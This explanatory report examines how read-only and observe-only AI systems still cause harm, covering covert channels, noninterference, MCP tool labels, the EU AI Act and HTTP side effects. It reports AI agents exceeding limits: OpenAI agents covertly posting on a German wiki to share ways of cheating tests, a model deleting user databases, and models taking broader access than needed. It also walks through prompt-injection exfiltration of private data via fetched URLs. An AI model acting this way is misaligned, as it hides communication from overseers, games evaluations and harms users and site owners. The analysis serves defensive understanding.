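# How Observe-Only and Read-Only AI Systems Cause Harm

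## What a passive AI system is and how it can affect the world

Passive AI systems read, watch or suggest, but have no permission to act on what they find. They include browsing assistants, patrol robots, fraud monitors, forecasting models and recommendation engines. In July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) described a test of Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, whose web tool could only fetch pages. The test website still obtained Paul's name, employer and home town from Claude, solely through which links the tool fetched.

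Passive systems vary in what they are permitted to do. A read-only system is software that may retrieve data but not, by its stated permissions, change anything, such as Claude's fetch tool or an assistant with search access to a company database. An observe-only system is meant to sense and report but not intervene, like a robot that patrols a car park or a program that watches bank transfers for signs of fraud. A suggest-only system gives a person an answer, forecast or ranking, and the person decides what to do about it. These labels describe what operators permit and intend, not how the systems affect their surroundings. Two other terms help describe those effects. A channel is any route by which a system's behaviour makes a difference to something outside it, and a side effect is a change in the world that is not part of the system's assigned task.

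People often treat passive systems as low-risk because they assume that a system that cannot act cannot do harm. Engineers have built this assumption into software. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, lets the maker of a tool label it read-only. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the label means that the tool "only reads data and has no side effects", so the program running the model may approve its use without asking the user. More than half of the 98,291 tools surveyed in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) carry the label, or about a quarter if the largest publisher is excluded. The most common set of labels marks a tool as both read-only and in contact with outside services. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) states explicitly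 that an attacker who tricks an agent into reading something causes no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something.

Limiting an AI system to read-only access makes good sense, because a model that cannot issue a delete command cannot wipe a database by mistake. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) grant that read-only access stops a system from modifying anything directly, but they add that the system can still cause harm if its outputs influence people or pass to systems with broader permissions.

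### What "cannot act" could mean

"Cannot act" might mean that a system has no write permission, that it does not intend to change anything, or that it has no effect on anything. Only the last of these would make the system safe.

Withholding write permission from an AI system restricts only what it can do through one interface, such as which commands a database will accept. It does not limit what the system's requests reveal or what people do with the results. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classifies sending an email as destructive. Sending one only adds to the mailbox, but the sender cannot take back what people have already read. The same classification says that a read "reads state, changes nothing". Judged by its consequences, however, a page fetch can be just as irreversible as an email, because the site's owner may learn something from the request and cannot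 unlearn it.

The Scientist AI research programme aims to build a powerful predictor without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model disinterested, meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Developers would train the model to explain a fixed body of data and never reward it for anything that happens after someone uses a prediction. A dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce one, given certain assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. The proof covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper notes that someone could still build the predictor into an agent. Even a flawless predictor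 would affect the world through the people who use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which also sets out the Scientist AI proposal, acknowledges that the answers of a pure question-answering system inform the decisions of users, who do act.

Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult a predictor because they want its answer to influence them. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% would prove correct because people would then put less money and effort into the company, but a forecast of 90% would also have proved correct. A forecaster has no effect only if nobody uses its forecasts, so a useful passive system will fail the "no effect" condition by design.

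### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has a standard vocabulary for the ways in which information can come to harm. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a US government standard, defines three objectives:

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people see the information. A hospital loses it when a stranger obtains a patient's record.
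- **Integrity** means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information. The hospital loses it when someone changes the allergy entry in that record.
- **Availability** means that people can reach the information reliably and in time. The hospital loses it when the records system is down as the patient arrives.

A ban on writing protects integrity at most. It doesn't protect confidentiality, because it still allows reading, or availability, because every read request uses some capacity. In one worked example from a NIST standard, a power plant controls the electricity supply of a military installation. Disclosure of the plant's sensor data would have no impact, but a loss of availability would have a high impact, which the standard defines as severe or catastrophic. A monitoring program with only read access would cause that loss if it queried the sensors often enough to stall them.

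Read-only access only partly protects the integrity of records. Some badly built servers alter records in response to a request that should only retrieve a page, and a clerk who trusts the system's wrong summary may type the error into the file.

### Covert channels

Security researchers recognized that a program could leak the data it reads half a century before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give confidential data to someone else's program and be sure that none of it reached the program's owner. He pointed out that a program that computes incorrectly leaves its wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually gives the customer no sign that anything has happened.

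One of Lampson's examples, which he credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, requires only permission to read. Many operating systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The confined program opens a file for reading to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. Its owner runs a second program that tries to open the same file for writing, which fails if the bit is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. Two more files act as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other to acknowledge it. By repeating this process, the confined program can send any message without writing any data.

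Another of Fraser's examples uses no files. A program can vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and a second program on the same machine can measure the resulting slowdown. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observes that a suitable code will transmit the message reliably as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for routes like system load, which nobody intended for passing information. He distinguished these from storage, such as files, and from legitimate channels that can carry something extra, such as the bill for the service. Later writers widened the term to include methods like the file lock, and it now usually means any route that carries information but was not designed for communication. Claude's page requests are closest to Lampson's example of the bill, because the tool has to send a request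 to work, and the choice of address can carry a message.

Total isolation would close every route, but Lampson thought it impractical because the confined program could then call no other program, not even the operating system. He instead proposed "masking", in which the customer, not the program, determines everything that goes into the outgoing channels. Anthropic's fix to the fetch tool is a partial form of masking. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the fix stopped the tool from following links on pages it had already fetched.

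Load is harder to mask, because the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate fake disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson's own less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

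### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact meaning to the idea of having no effect on an observer. They model a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as its users issue commands. Let w be a history of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees at the end of that history. Let p(w) be the same history after deleting every command issued by a group G. Then G does not interfere with another group, H, if for every possible history w and every user u in H

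out(w, u) = out(p(w), u).

If everything G did were removed and the rest were run again, nobody in H could tell the difference. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, says this idea provided formal foundations for military security policies.

Suppose G is a web agent, H is the owner of a website, and G's only action is to fetch one page from that site. The fetch adds a line to the owner's access log, so a single read is enough to violate noninterference.

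That does not prove harm, and an extra line in a log usually hurts nobody. Noninterference guarantees that a system cannot harm an observer through what the observer sees, because the observer would see exactly the same thing without the system. When the condition fails, a claim that the system is harmless needs a further argument about the effects of the difference. The result also depends on whose view the test covers. In Paul's demonstration, the user saw an ordinary conversation, and the leak showed up only in the attacker's server log.

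The guarantee covers only what the model of the system includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function captures all the information the system gives its users, and they leave aside what people infer from information they are allowed to have. A slow reply, for example, counts as a difference only if the modelled output includes delay.

Researchers have recently applied noninterference to language-model agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for programs that call language models, covering leaks through a program's choice of its next step as well as through the data it copies. *PACE* (2026) uses a probabilistic version, which suits models whose behaviour varies from run to run, and counts the answer shown to the user as one of the ways data can leave. However, strict noninterference is too restrictive for most useful systems. *Confuse the Model, Control the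 Flow* (2026) mentions two established ways of relaxing it. One is declassification, which makes the necessary exceptions explicit so that someone can audit them. The other is to measure how much information leaks, rather than only whether any does.

### Prompt injection

Reading also exposes a system to manipulation by whoever wrote the material. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something an AI system reads, which the system then follows. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, attributes this weakness to how language models take in text. The developer's instructions and the contents of a web page arrive in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and nothing in that sequence separates commands from data. The attack is called "indirect" when the instructions come through a document, web page or tool rather than from the user.

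The term applies only if the model obeys the planted text. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction on this point about an exploit in which the model never followed any instruction from the malicious website. Willison now calls it a "confused environment attack" because the agent's environment made the exploit possible.

A hijacked read can do damage by itself if it sends data out. Shavit built a checker that compares each of an agent's tool calls with a plan derived from the user's request, and ran it on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while attackers plant instructions. Of the benchmark's 69 tools, 44 read the user's own data, 24 write or act outwardly, and one fetches web pages. With the full checker applied to every call, 2.0% of attacks reached a harmful step. The rate stayed at 2.0% when the 44 local reads were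 exempted from checking, but rose to 5.8% when the web fetch was also exempted, because a page's address can carry data out.

The unchanged 2.0% is weak evidence that reads are harmless. Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read, so exempting local reads could hardly have changed the figure. Shavit also acknowledges that an attack that leaked data through reads alone would fall under the exemption. The percentages come from an agent built on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs. Newer models are evidently harder to hijack, though Paul's attack worked on a commercial assistant in mid-2026.

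### Routes from a passive system to the world

Leaks and hijacked reads are only some of the ways a passive system affects the world. The table lists the main ones, with examples from the kinds of system where they matter most.

| Route | How it makes a difference | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | Asking for data is itself a message, and its address and timing reach whoever runs the server | A web agent gives away private data in the addresses it fetches, or sets off a change on a badly built site |
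| Load and presence | Reading uses up capacity, and a physical machine takes up space | A web agent slows a small site for its human visitors; a patrol robot blocks a pavement |
| Output that people act on | Someone treats an alarm, a score or a ranking as grounds for a decision | A monitor's false alarm brings the police to an innocent person; a forecaster's risk score leads a bank to refuse a loan |
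| Adaptation by those observed, predicted or advised | People or other systems change their own behaviour in response | Staff work differently under a monitor; investors desert a firm after a bleak forecast; a recommender's users come to want more of what it shows them |

Lampson's analysis covers requests and load because he was concerned with data leaking out. Output and adaptation work through the people around the system, whom its permissions do not constrain, so a risk rating based on permissions alone will miss both. Output leads its recipients to act on someone else, as when police respond to a false alarm. Adaptation occurs when the people under observation change their own conduct, such as staff keeping out of a camera's field of view, and they may do so even if nobody ever looks at the footage.

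## How risk schemes rate passive systems

Capability-based classification rates a system's risk by what it is able or permitted to do, such as read, write, delete or pay. A software standard, an engineering guide, an EU law and AI companies' safety policies all use versions of it. They differ in how much they rely on the distinction between reading and writing, and the EU law also considers whether a system influences decisions.

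### The Model Context Protocol's tool labels

The read-only label is one of four yes-or-no labels in the Model Context Protocol. A server (the program that offers the tools) can attach them to each tool, and a client (the program running the language model) reads them. A post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) gives each label's default value and an example of how a client might use it.

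| Label | What it records | Value if missing | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | False | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | Whether the tool's changes can destroy something, as opposed to adding to it | True | If true, show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments | False | If true, retry after a failure |
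| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool writes, may destroy data and reaches outside systems. However, many servers don't label their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The server's developer sets the labels, and nothing in the protocol ensures that they are accurate. The specification therefore calls them hints and tells clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the project's software kits, warns that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on labels from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust.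 As a compromise, each client decides how much weight to give the labels. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. If a developer wrongly labels a tool read-only, the user may therefore lose the chance to object.

Even when the labels are accurate, none of the four records whether a tool can send private data out. Fetching a web page does not modify the page, so a developer can truthfully set readOnlyHint to true for a fetch tool. The tool should also carry openWorldHint, but the suggested response to that label is to be wary of what the tool returns. The post suggests that a client could block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, but the client's developer would have to add that rule.

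The Model Context Protocol project released a new specification on 28 July 2026. The main changes listed on its blog concern areas such as connections, caching and authorization, not the labels.

### OpenAI's tool ratings

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk. It suggests four factors to consider: whether the tool can write or only read, how easily someone can reverse its effects, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The ratings can trigger automatic precautions, such as pausing for a further check. The guide also separates "data" tools, which retrieve information, from "action" tools, which perform tasks such as updating records or sending messages. Its examples of data tools include querying a transaction database and searching the web.

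The four factors can rank tools in the wrong order by their risk to confidentiality. A web search scores low on all four because it is read-only, leaves nothing to reverse, usually needs no access to the user's accounts and costs almost nothing. But each search sends words chosen by the model to an outside company, and if the model has just read a patient's file, those words may include the diagnosis. A query to the hospital's own database scores higher because it needs account permissions, even though its results may never leave the building.

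The guide does not present its list of factors as complete, and it separately recommends a filter that checks the model's output for personal information. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Safety in building agents*, also warns that attackers may use prompt injection to extract private data. OpenAI clearly knows about the risk, but a developer who rates tools by the four listed factors will miss it.

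### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those for a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Any one of four conditions is enough for the exemption. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must intend it to do one of the following:

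- "perform a narrow procedural task";
- "improve the result of a previously completed human activity";
- "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" in one of the listed areas.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, finances, health, behaviour or similar traits. Many passive systems therefore remain high-risk, including software that scores individual employees from their keystrokes.

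The test in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act is better than one based on read or write access because it considers a system's influence on decisions. The Act's definition of an AI system includes predictions and recommendations that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The weakness of Article 6(3) is that its four conditions depend on what the provider intends. Suppose software translates the documents in benefit claims before an official decides them. The provider could reasonably call this a preparatory task. But if the software mistranslates a date so that a claimant seems to have applied late, an official who reads only the translation may refuse the claim.

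When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7(2) requires it to consider, in addition to intent, how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, how much the affected people depend on the outcome, and how easily someone can reverse it. None of these additional factors appears among the four conditions for an exemption.

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 6(3) unchanged. Providers who use the exemption must still document their assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. An earlier proposal would have dropped the registration duty, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, but the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. The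 final regulation keeps registration but deletes two of the items providers had to enter.

The Omnibus also postponed the classification rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

For AI built into regulated products, the Omnibus added a test under which a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The test does not depend on the system's permissions, so a program that only reads a boiler's pressure and warns the staff could meet it. If the program failed to warn them, staff who relied on it might not notice that the pressure was dangerous.

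### Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. A capability threshold in such a framework is a level of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 26 May, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research and development. The research threshold concerns AI that compresses two years of progress in overall AI capabilities, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

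The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now also publishes reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models.

Even a model without write access could cross the weapons threshold, because its answers could help someone build a weapon. But the thresholds apply to the model, wherever it runs. The same model would get the same rating whether it helped with homework or read a hospital's mailbox. That is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes, but a rating below the threshold isn't evidence that the hospital's deployment is safe.

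Abilities are also harder to establish than permissions. A tester can check whether a database account can write by attempting one write. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### The argument for read-only access

Removing write access prevents some real failures. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorization while working for them. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes the losses as significant and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks. The entry is a short AI-generated summary that doesn't count the cases or explain how the deletions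 happened, so it doesn't establish how common the problem was. A read-only database account rejects delete commands regardless of why the model sends them. A coding assistant needs some write access, but its user can limit that access to one project folder and keep the live database read-only.

Training the model to behave well is a weaker protection. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-weight model that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. When attackers planted requests to delete a user account and presented them as software tests, the trained model carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused. According to Li and Zhao, the training had taught the model to spot suspicious wording, and these requests contained none.

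Models also overreach when nobody attacks them. In another experiment that Li and Zhao cite, leading models kept to the minimum access for the task in fewer than 15% of requests. Broad tools tend to be easier to call because a tool that covers the whole account may need no further details, while one limited to a single folder needs the folder's name. Li and Zhao conclude that a mechanism outside the model should compare each action with the authority the user granted. A read-only account is a simple mechanism of this kind.

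Read and write labels also save the user's attention for the calls that most need it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that asking for approval before every tool call leads to alert fatigue. A user who approves everything by reflex offers little protection. If the client lets reads through and asks before deletions, the user is more likely to look at the deletions. Developers can add the labels with almost no effort, and about 17% of users of GitHub's Model Context Protocol server already turn on its read-only mode, according to the Model Context Protocol post.

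Anyone with access to a tool's code can check its label instead of trusting it. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as only writing text to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. They propose an automatic analysis that finds all such effects by reading the code without running it. The analysis cannot determine in advance which file a tool will write to, so they add small sandboxes that check each write as it happens. A prototype, tested on a real tool server, found effects that no sandbox covered. The method requires developers to cooperate because it needs the source code and proof that the server is running it.

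Even a complete and accurate list of a tool's effects may not settle whether the tool is safe. Adam and colleagues note that logging the code a tool generates might be acceptable in an open-source project but a severe leak in a company's private one.

### What a list of permissions leaves out

A rating based on permissions depends only on which operations a system may perform. The harm also depends on at least four other things: what else the AI holds, who acts on its output, how many people it affects, and which system receives its requests. Two deployments with the same permissions get the same rating even if they differ on all four.

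The Model Context Protocol post makes this point with a tool called search_emails, and a worked example based on it shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an assistant can only search a user's mailbox and show its answers as plain text on the user's screen. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions telling the assistant to find a password-reset code. If the assistant follows them, it shows the user their own code. The attacker gains nothing, though a planted email could still mislead the user.

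Suppose the user adds a second tool, which fetches web pages. In the email, the attacker tells the model to find the reset code, add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and fetch that address. The server logs the code, and the attacker may be able to use it to take over the account. The model's permission to search the mailbox is the same as before. Both tools are correctly labelled read-only, so a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would not have asked the user to approve either step.

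Willison calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox alone supplies the first two, because it holds private messages and anyone can send it an email. The fetch tool supplies the third. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a design guideline, likewise limits how many risky properties an agent may combine. In March 2026 developers had five open proposals for new Model Context Protocol labels or related features. Several would help a client detect when a session contains all three parts of the trifecta.

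Combined tools can leak data without an attacker. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a secret access key into a new project and then publish the project, as the user had asked. Each step was an ordinary response to a request, and neither tool was faulty.

A system's risk depends as much on who receives its output as on its tools. A fraud score might go to an analyst who phones the customer before acting, or to a bank that freezes every account above a cut-off. The scoring program has the same read access in both cases, but a wrong score leads to an unnecessary phone call in the first and can leave a customer unable to pay rent in the second.

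A system used on more people can do more harm, even if its permissions and error rate stay the same. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly marks down 1% of suitable applicants. It would mark down about one at a firm with 100 suitable applicants, but about 10,000 on a job site with a million, and many of those people would face the same error at every employer on the site.

The receiving system is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook, because the person granting permission often knows little about it. Li and Zhao propose that an agent's action is safe if it accomplishes what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and is not controlled by an attacker. An agent that reads thousands of pages from a small website to answer a research question can meet all three conditions and still make the site unusable for everyone else, harming an owner who was never asked for permission.

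## Read requests that change or overload other systems

A read-only web agent can only request pages, but the website's software determines what each request does. The software may delete a record, or take so long to prepare the page that other visitors get no response.

### GET, POST and "safe" methods

Browsers and agents talk to websites through HTTP, the web's message format. Every request begins with a method, a word that tells the server what the sender wants. A GET request is the standard message for retrieving a page, and by convention it should change nothing. A POST request submits data for the server to process. Editing a wiki normally takes both:

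1. The reader opens an article. The browser sends a GET request with the article's address, and the server returns the text.
2. The reader clicks "Edit". The browser sends another GET request, and the server returns a form with the text in it.
3. The reader corrects a sentence and clicks "Save". The browser sends a POST request containing the new text, which the server stores.

Only the last step should alter the wiki. Following a link sends a GET request, and search engines follow every link they find because they rely on the convention that GET requests only read data. But HTTP does not enforce this convention. A programmer decides what code runs when a GET request reaches an address, and that code can delete a file.

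The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, classes GET and a few other methods as "safe", meaning that a client using them neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Safe requests can still have side effects. The standard's examples include an access log that fills the disk and crashes the server, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser. Both requests count as safe because the client did not ask for those results. The standard makes the website's owner responsible for preventing worse side effects. For example, if an address ending in "do=delete" triggers a deletion, the owner must disable the deletion for GET requests.

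"Safe" therefore describes what the client asks for. A developer who limits an agent to GET requests still depends on the owners of every site the agent visits to make sure those requests don't change anything. Some of those owners wrote their software decades ago and no longer maintain it.

### Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a free program that made browsing faster. It fetched some of the pages linked from the current page in advance, so they were ready if the user clicked on them.

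Users of Backpack, an online notebook made by 37signals, soon found that some of their pages had disappeared. Backpack's "delete" controls were ordinary links, so fetching one deleted something. Many web applications of the time worked the same way. Some asked the user to confirm, but a script in the page produced that prompt, and the accelerator requested the link without running the script.

Search engines had followed links for years without causing this problem on a similar scale, mainly because they were not logged in. The accelerator ran on the user's computer and its requests carried the user's login, so to Backpack they looked like the user clicking "delete". Requests from an AI agent that browses through its user's logged-in accounts can look like the user's own in the same way.

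Google stopped offering the program to new users within about a week. Developers argued over who was to blame. The HTTP standard of the time already advised against using GET for anything but retrieval, so the web applications were at fault under it, but users had still lost their notes because of a program that only read.

### The German wiki

Neither Google nor the user intended the deletions in the Backpack case, but agents in a 2026 incident deliberately changed the site they were reading. Researchers interviewed by Satter and Seetharaman for the Reuters article *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* said OpenAI had probably given the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to scan the web for answers without posting anything. From May to July, the agents nonetheless used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming,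 as a message board. Willison explains that this was possible because the wiki saved edits sent as read requests.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, counts more than 15,000 edits over two months, or about 250 a day. The agents used them to share ways of cheating on tests OpenAI had set. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, reports more than 18,000 messages without explaining the difference.

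The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Deletions began in June, but the agents kept posting. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. He did not blame the AI and said responsibility lies "with the people and organizations behind it".

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered the messages. According to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026), they recognised the agents by their speed and by usernames such as "OpenAIResearcher". About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The researchers also noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down.

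Reuters reported the incident on 4 September. Unnamed employees said that OpenAI had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had advised against investigating. It called the incident misalignment, meaning that the AI had failed to follow human intentions. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases and promised to publish a reporting framework. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

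Volunteers then looked for traces on other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how one volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Investigators who spoke to Reuters all counted more than 10 further sites, and one group counted 23. These totals are less certain than the evidence about DseWiki because most of the finds were a handful of posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company.

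Under the HTTP standard, the accelerator's requests were safe because nobody intended a deletion. An agent that sends a GET request to save a message does intend a change, so its request is not safe under the standard, even though GET is a safe method. A filter that checks only the method will let both kinds of request through. It gives some protection against an agent that might change a site by accident, but much less against one looking for a way to write to it.

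### Logs and statistics pages

Even a well-built website typically keeps an access log, with a line for each request that records the time, the visitor's network address, the page requested and the name sent by the visitor's software. The visitor chooses some of that text, so anyone who can request a page can add their own words to a file on someone else's server.

Most site owners keep their logs private, but some publish statistics based on them, such as a list of the most requested addresses. Reading such a site therefore also writes to a public page. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case at Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests also put the agents' queries to an FBI crime-statistics service and one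 user's access key into a log that anyone could see.

The crime figures were public, so the exposed key was the more serious problem. Anyone who copied it could use the service in the key owner's name. The requests also distorted the statistics, so a press officer who trusted those numbers would think that one campus story had been very popular. The link to OpenAI rests on the work of an independent researcher, Kenneth DeGraff. Vanderbilt did not reply to Reuters.

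Log entries can also affect the people and systems that use them later. If an administrator asks a language model to summarise the day's traffic, the model reads text that strangers wrote, some of which could be a prompt injection. Some companies use their logs to bill advertisers by the click or rank articles by the number of visits. An agent that opens the same article 500 times while checking a fact could move it up the ranking.

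### Databases in read-only mode

Many business assistants query a database directly, and their developers often describe the connection as read-only. The protection this gives depends on where the developer puts the restriction. An instruction in the model's prompt is weakest because the model may not follow it. A check in the program between the model and the database is stronger, but a bug in that program can undo it.

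In 2025 security researchers at Datadog, a monitoring software company, found such a mistake in a tool that Anthropic had published as an example of how to connect a model to a PostgreSQL database. The tool opened a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which the database blocks changes to its tables, and then passed on whatever the model had written. But it accepted several commands at once, so if the first command ended the transaction, the next could delete data. The flaw would have done little damage if the tool had logged in with an account without write access, but many developers use an account with full rights because they already have one.

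PostgreSQL's read-only mode, which the manual calls a "high-level notion of read-only", blocks only certain commands, such as inserting rows or dropping tables. It still allows SELECT, the ordinary command for reading data, which can also call functions, small programs stored in the database. One built-in function disconnects another user's session. An optional one opens a second connection to a database and can write through it if that connection uses a login with more permissions. The assistant's account permissions determine whether it can call these functions, so an administrator has to check access to functions as well as tables.

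An ordinary SELECT can also block other people's work. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant runs a ten-minute report on the appointments table. PostgreSQL places a light lock on the table, which lets others read and write but stops them from altering its structure. Two minutes later, an administrator tries to add a column. This change normally takes a fraction of a second, but it requires exclusive access to the table, so it waits for the report to finish. Every later request for the table queues behind the change, and the reception desk cannot book or look up an appointment for the next eight minutes.

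A time limit on queries would prevent most of that delay but would also cancel some legitimate long reports. The hospital could instead give the assistant a separate copy of the database. The copy costs money to run and may lag slightly behind the original, which matters if someone asks whether a bed is free now.

### What AI crawlers do to public websites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that the bandwidth it used to deliver images and video had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated programs were collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. On those figures, a page view by a bot was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as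 one by a person.

The difference comes from which pages they read. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres around the world, and those are the articles most people want. A crawler that reads everything also requests obscure pages that nobody nearby has read lately, which have to come from the main data centres.

Libraries, museums and archives have similar trouble, and smaller budgets to deal with it. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed 43 such institutions. Traffic had recently increased at 39 of them, and 27 of the 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members host free research papers, over 90% of the 66 respondents reported aggressive bots, usually more than once a week. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer, so neither survey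 shows how common the trouble is overall. Many respondents were also guessing who sent the traffic, because scrapers are often disguised.

A large number of requests does not by itself show that they caused harm. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports that the scans took place over three months. That averages about one request every eight minutes, which almost any server could handle. If the scans caused problems, they must have come in bursts, used unusually large amounts of server resources per request or raised a security concern.

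### The Wikidata outage

In May 2026, read requests stopped other people from writing. Wikidata is a free database of facts that supports Wikipedia, and its query service lets anyone ask questions such as which rivers flow through a given country. The service partly failed from 7 to 11 May. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old.

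Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes how scrapers sent so many heavy queries to the Wikidata query service that its database slowed down and began to reject requests. It rejected requests from ordinary users and from Wikimedia's own program for copying new Wikidata edits into the service, so the service's data fell further and further behind. This triggered a Wikidata safeguard that slows down requests to the main site until the query service catches up.

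Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes an earlier slowdown, in November 2025, that involved the same safeguard. Bots that edit Wikidata were due to be told to slow down whenever the delay passed ten minutes. Engineers looking for the cause saw no blatantly abusive traffic with their usual tools.

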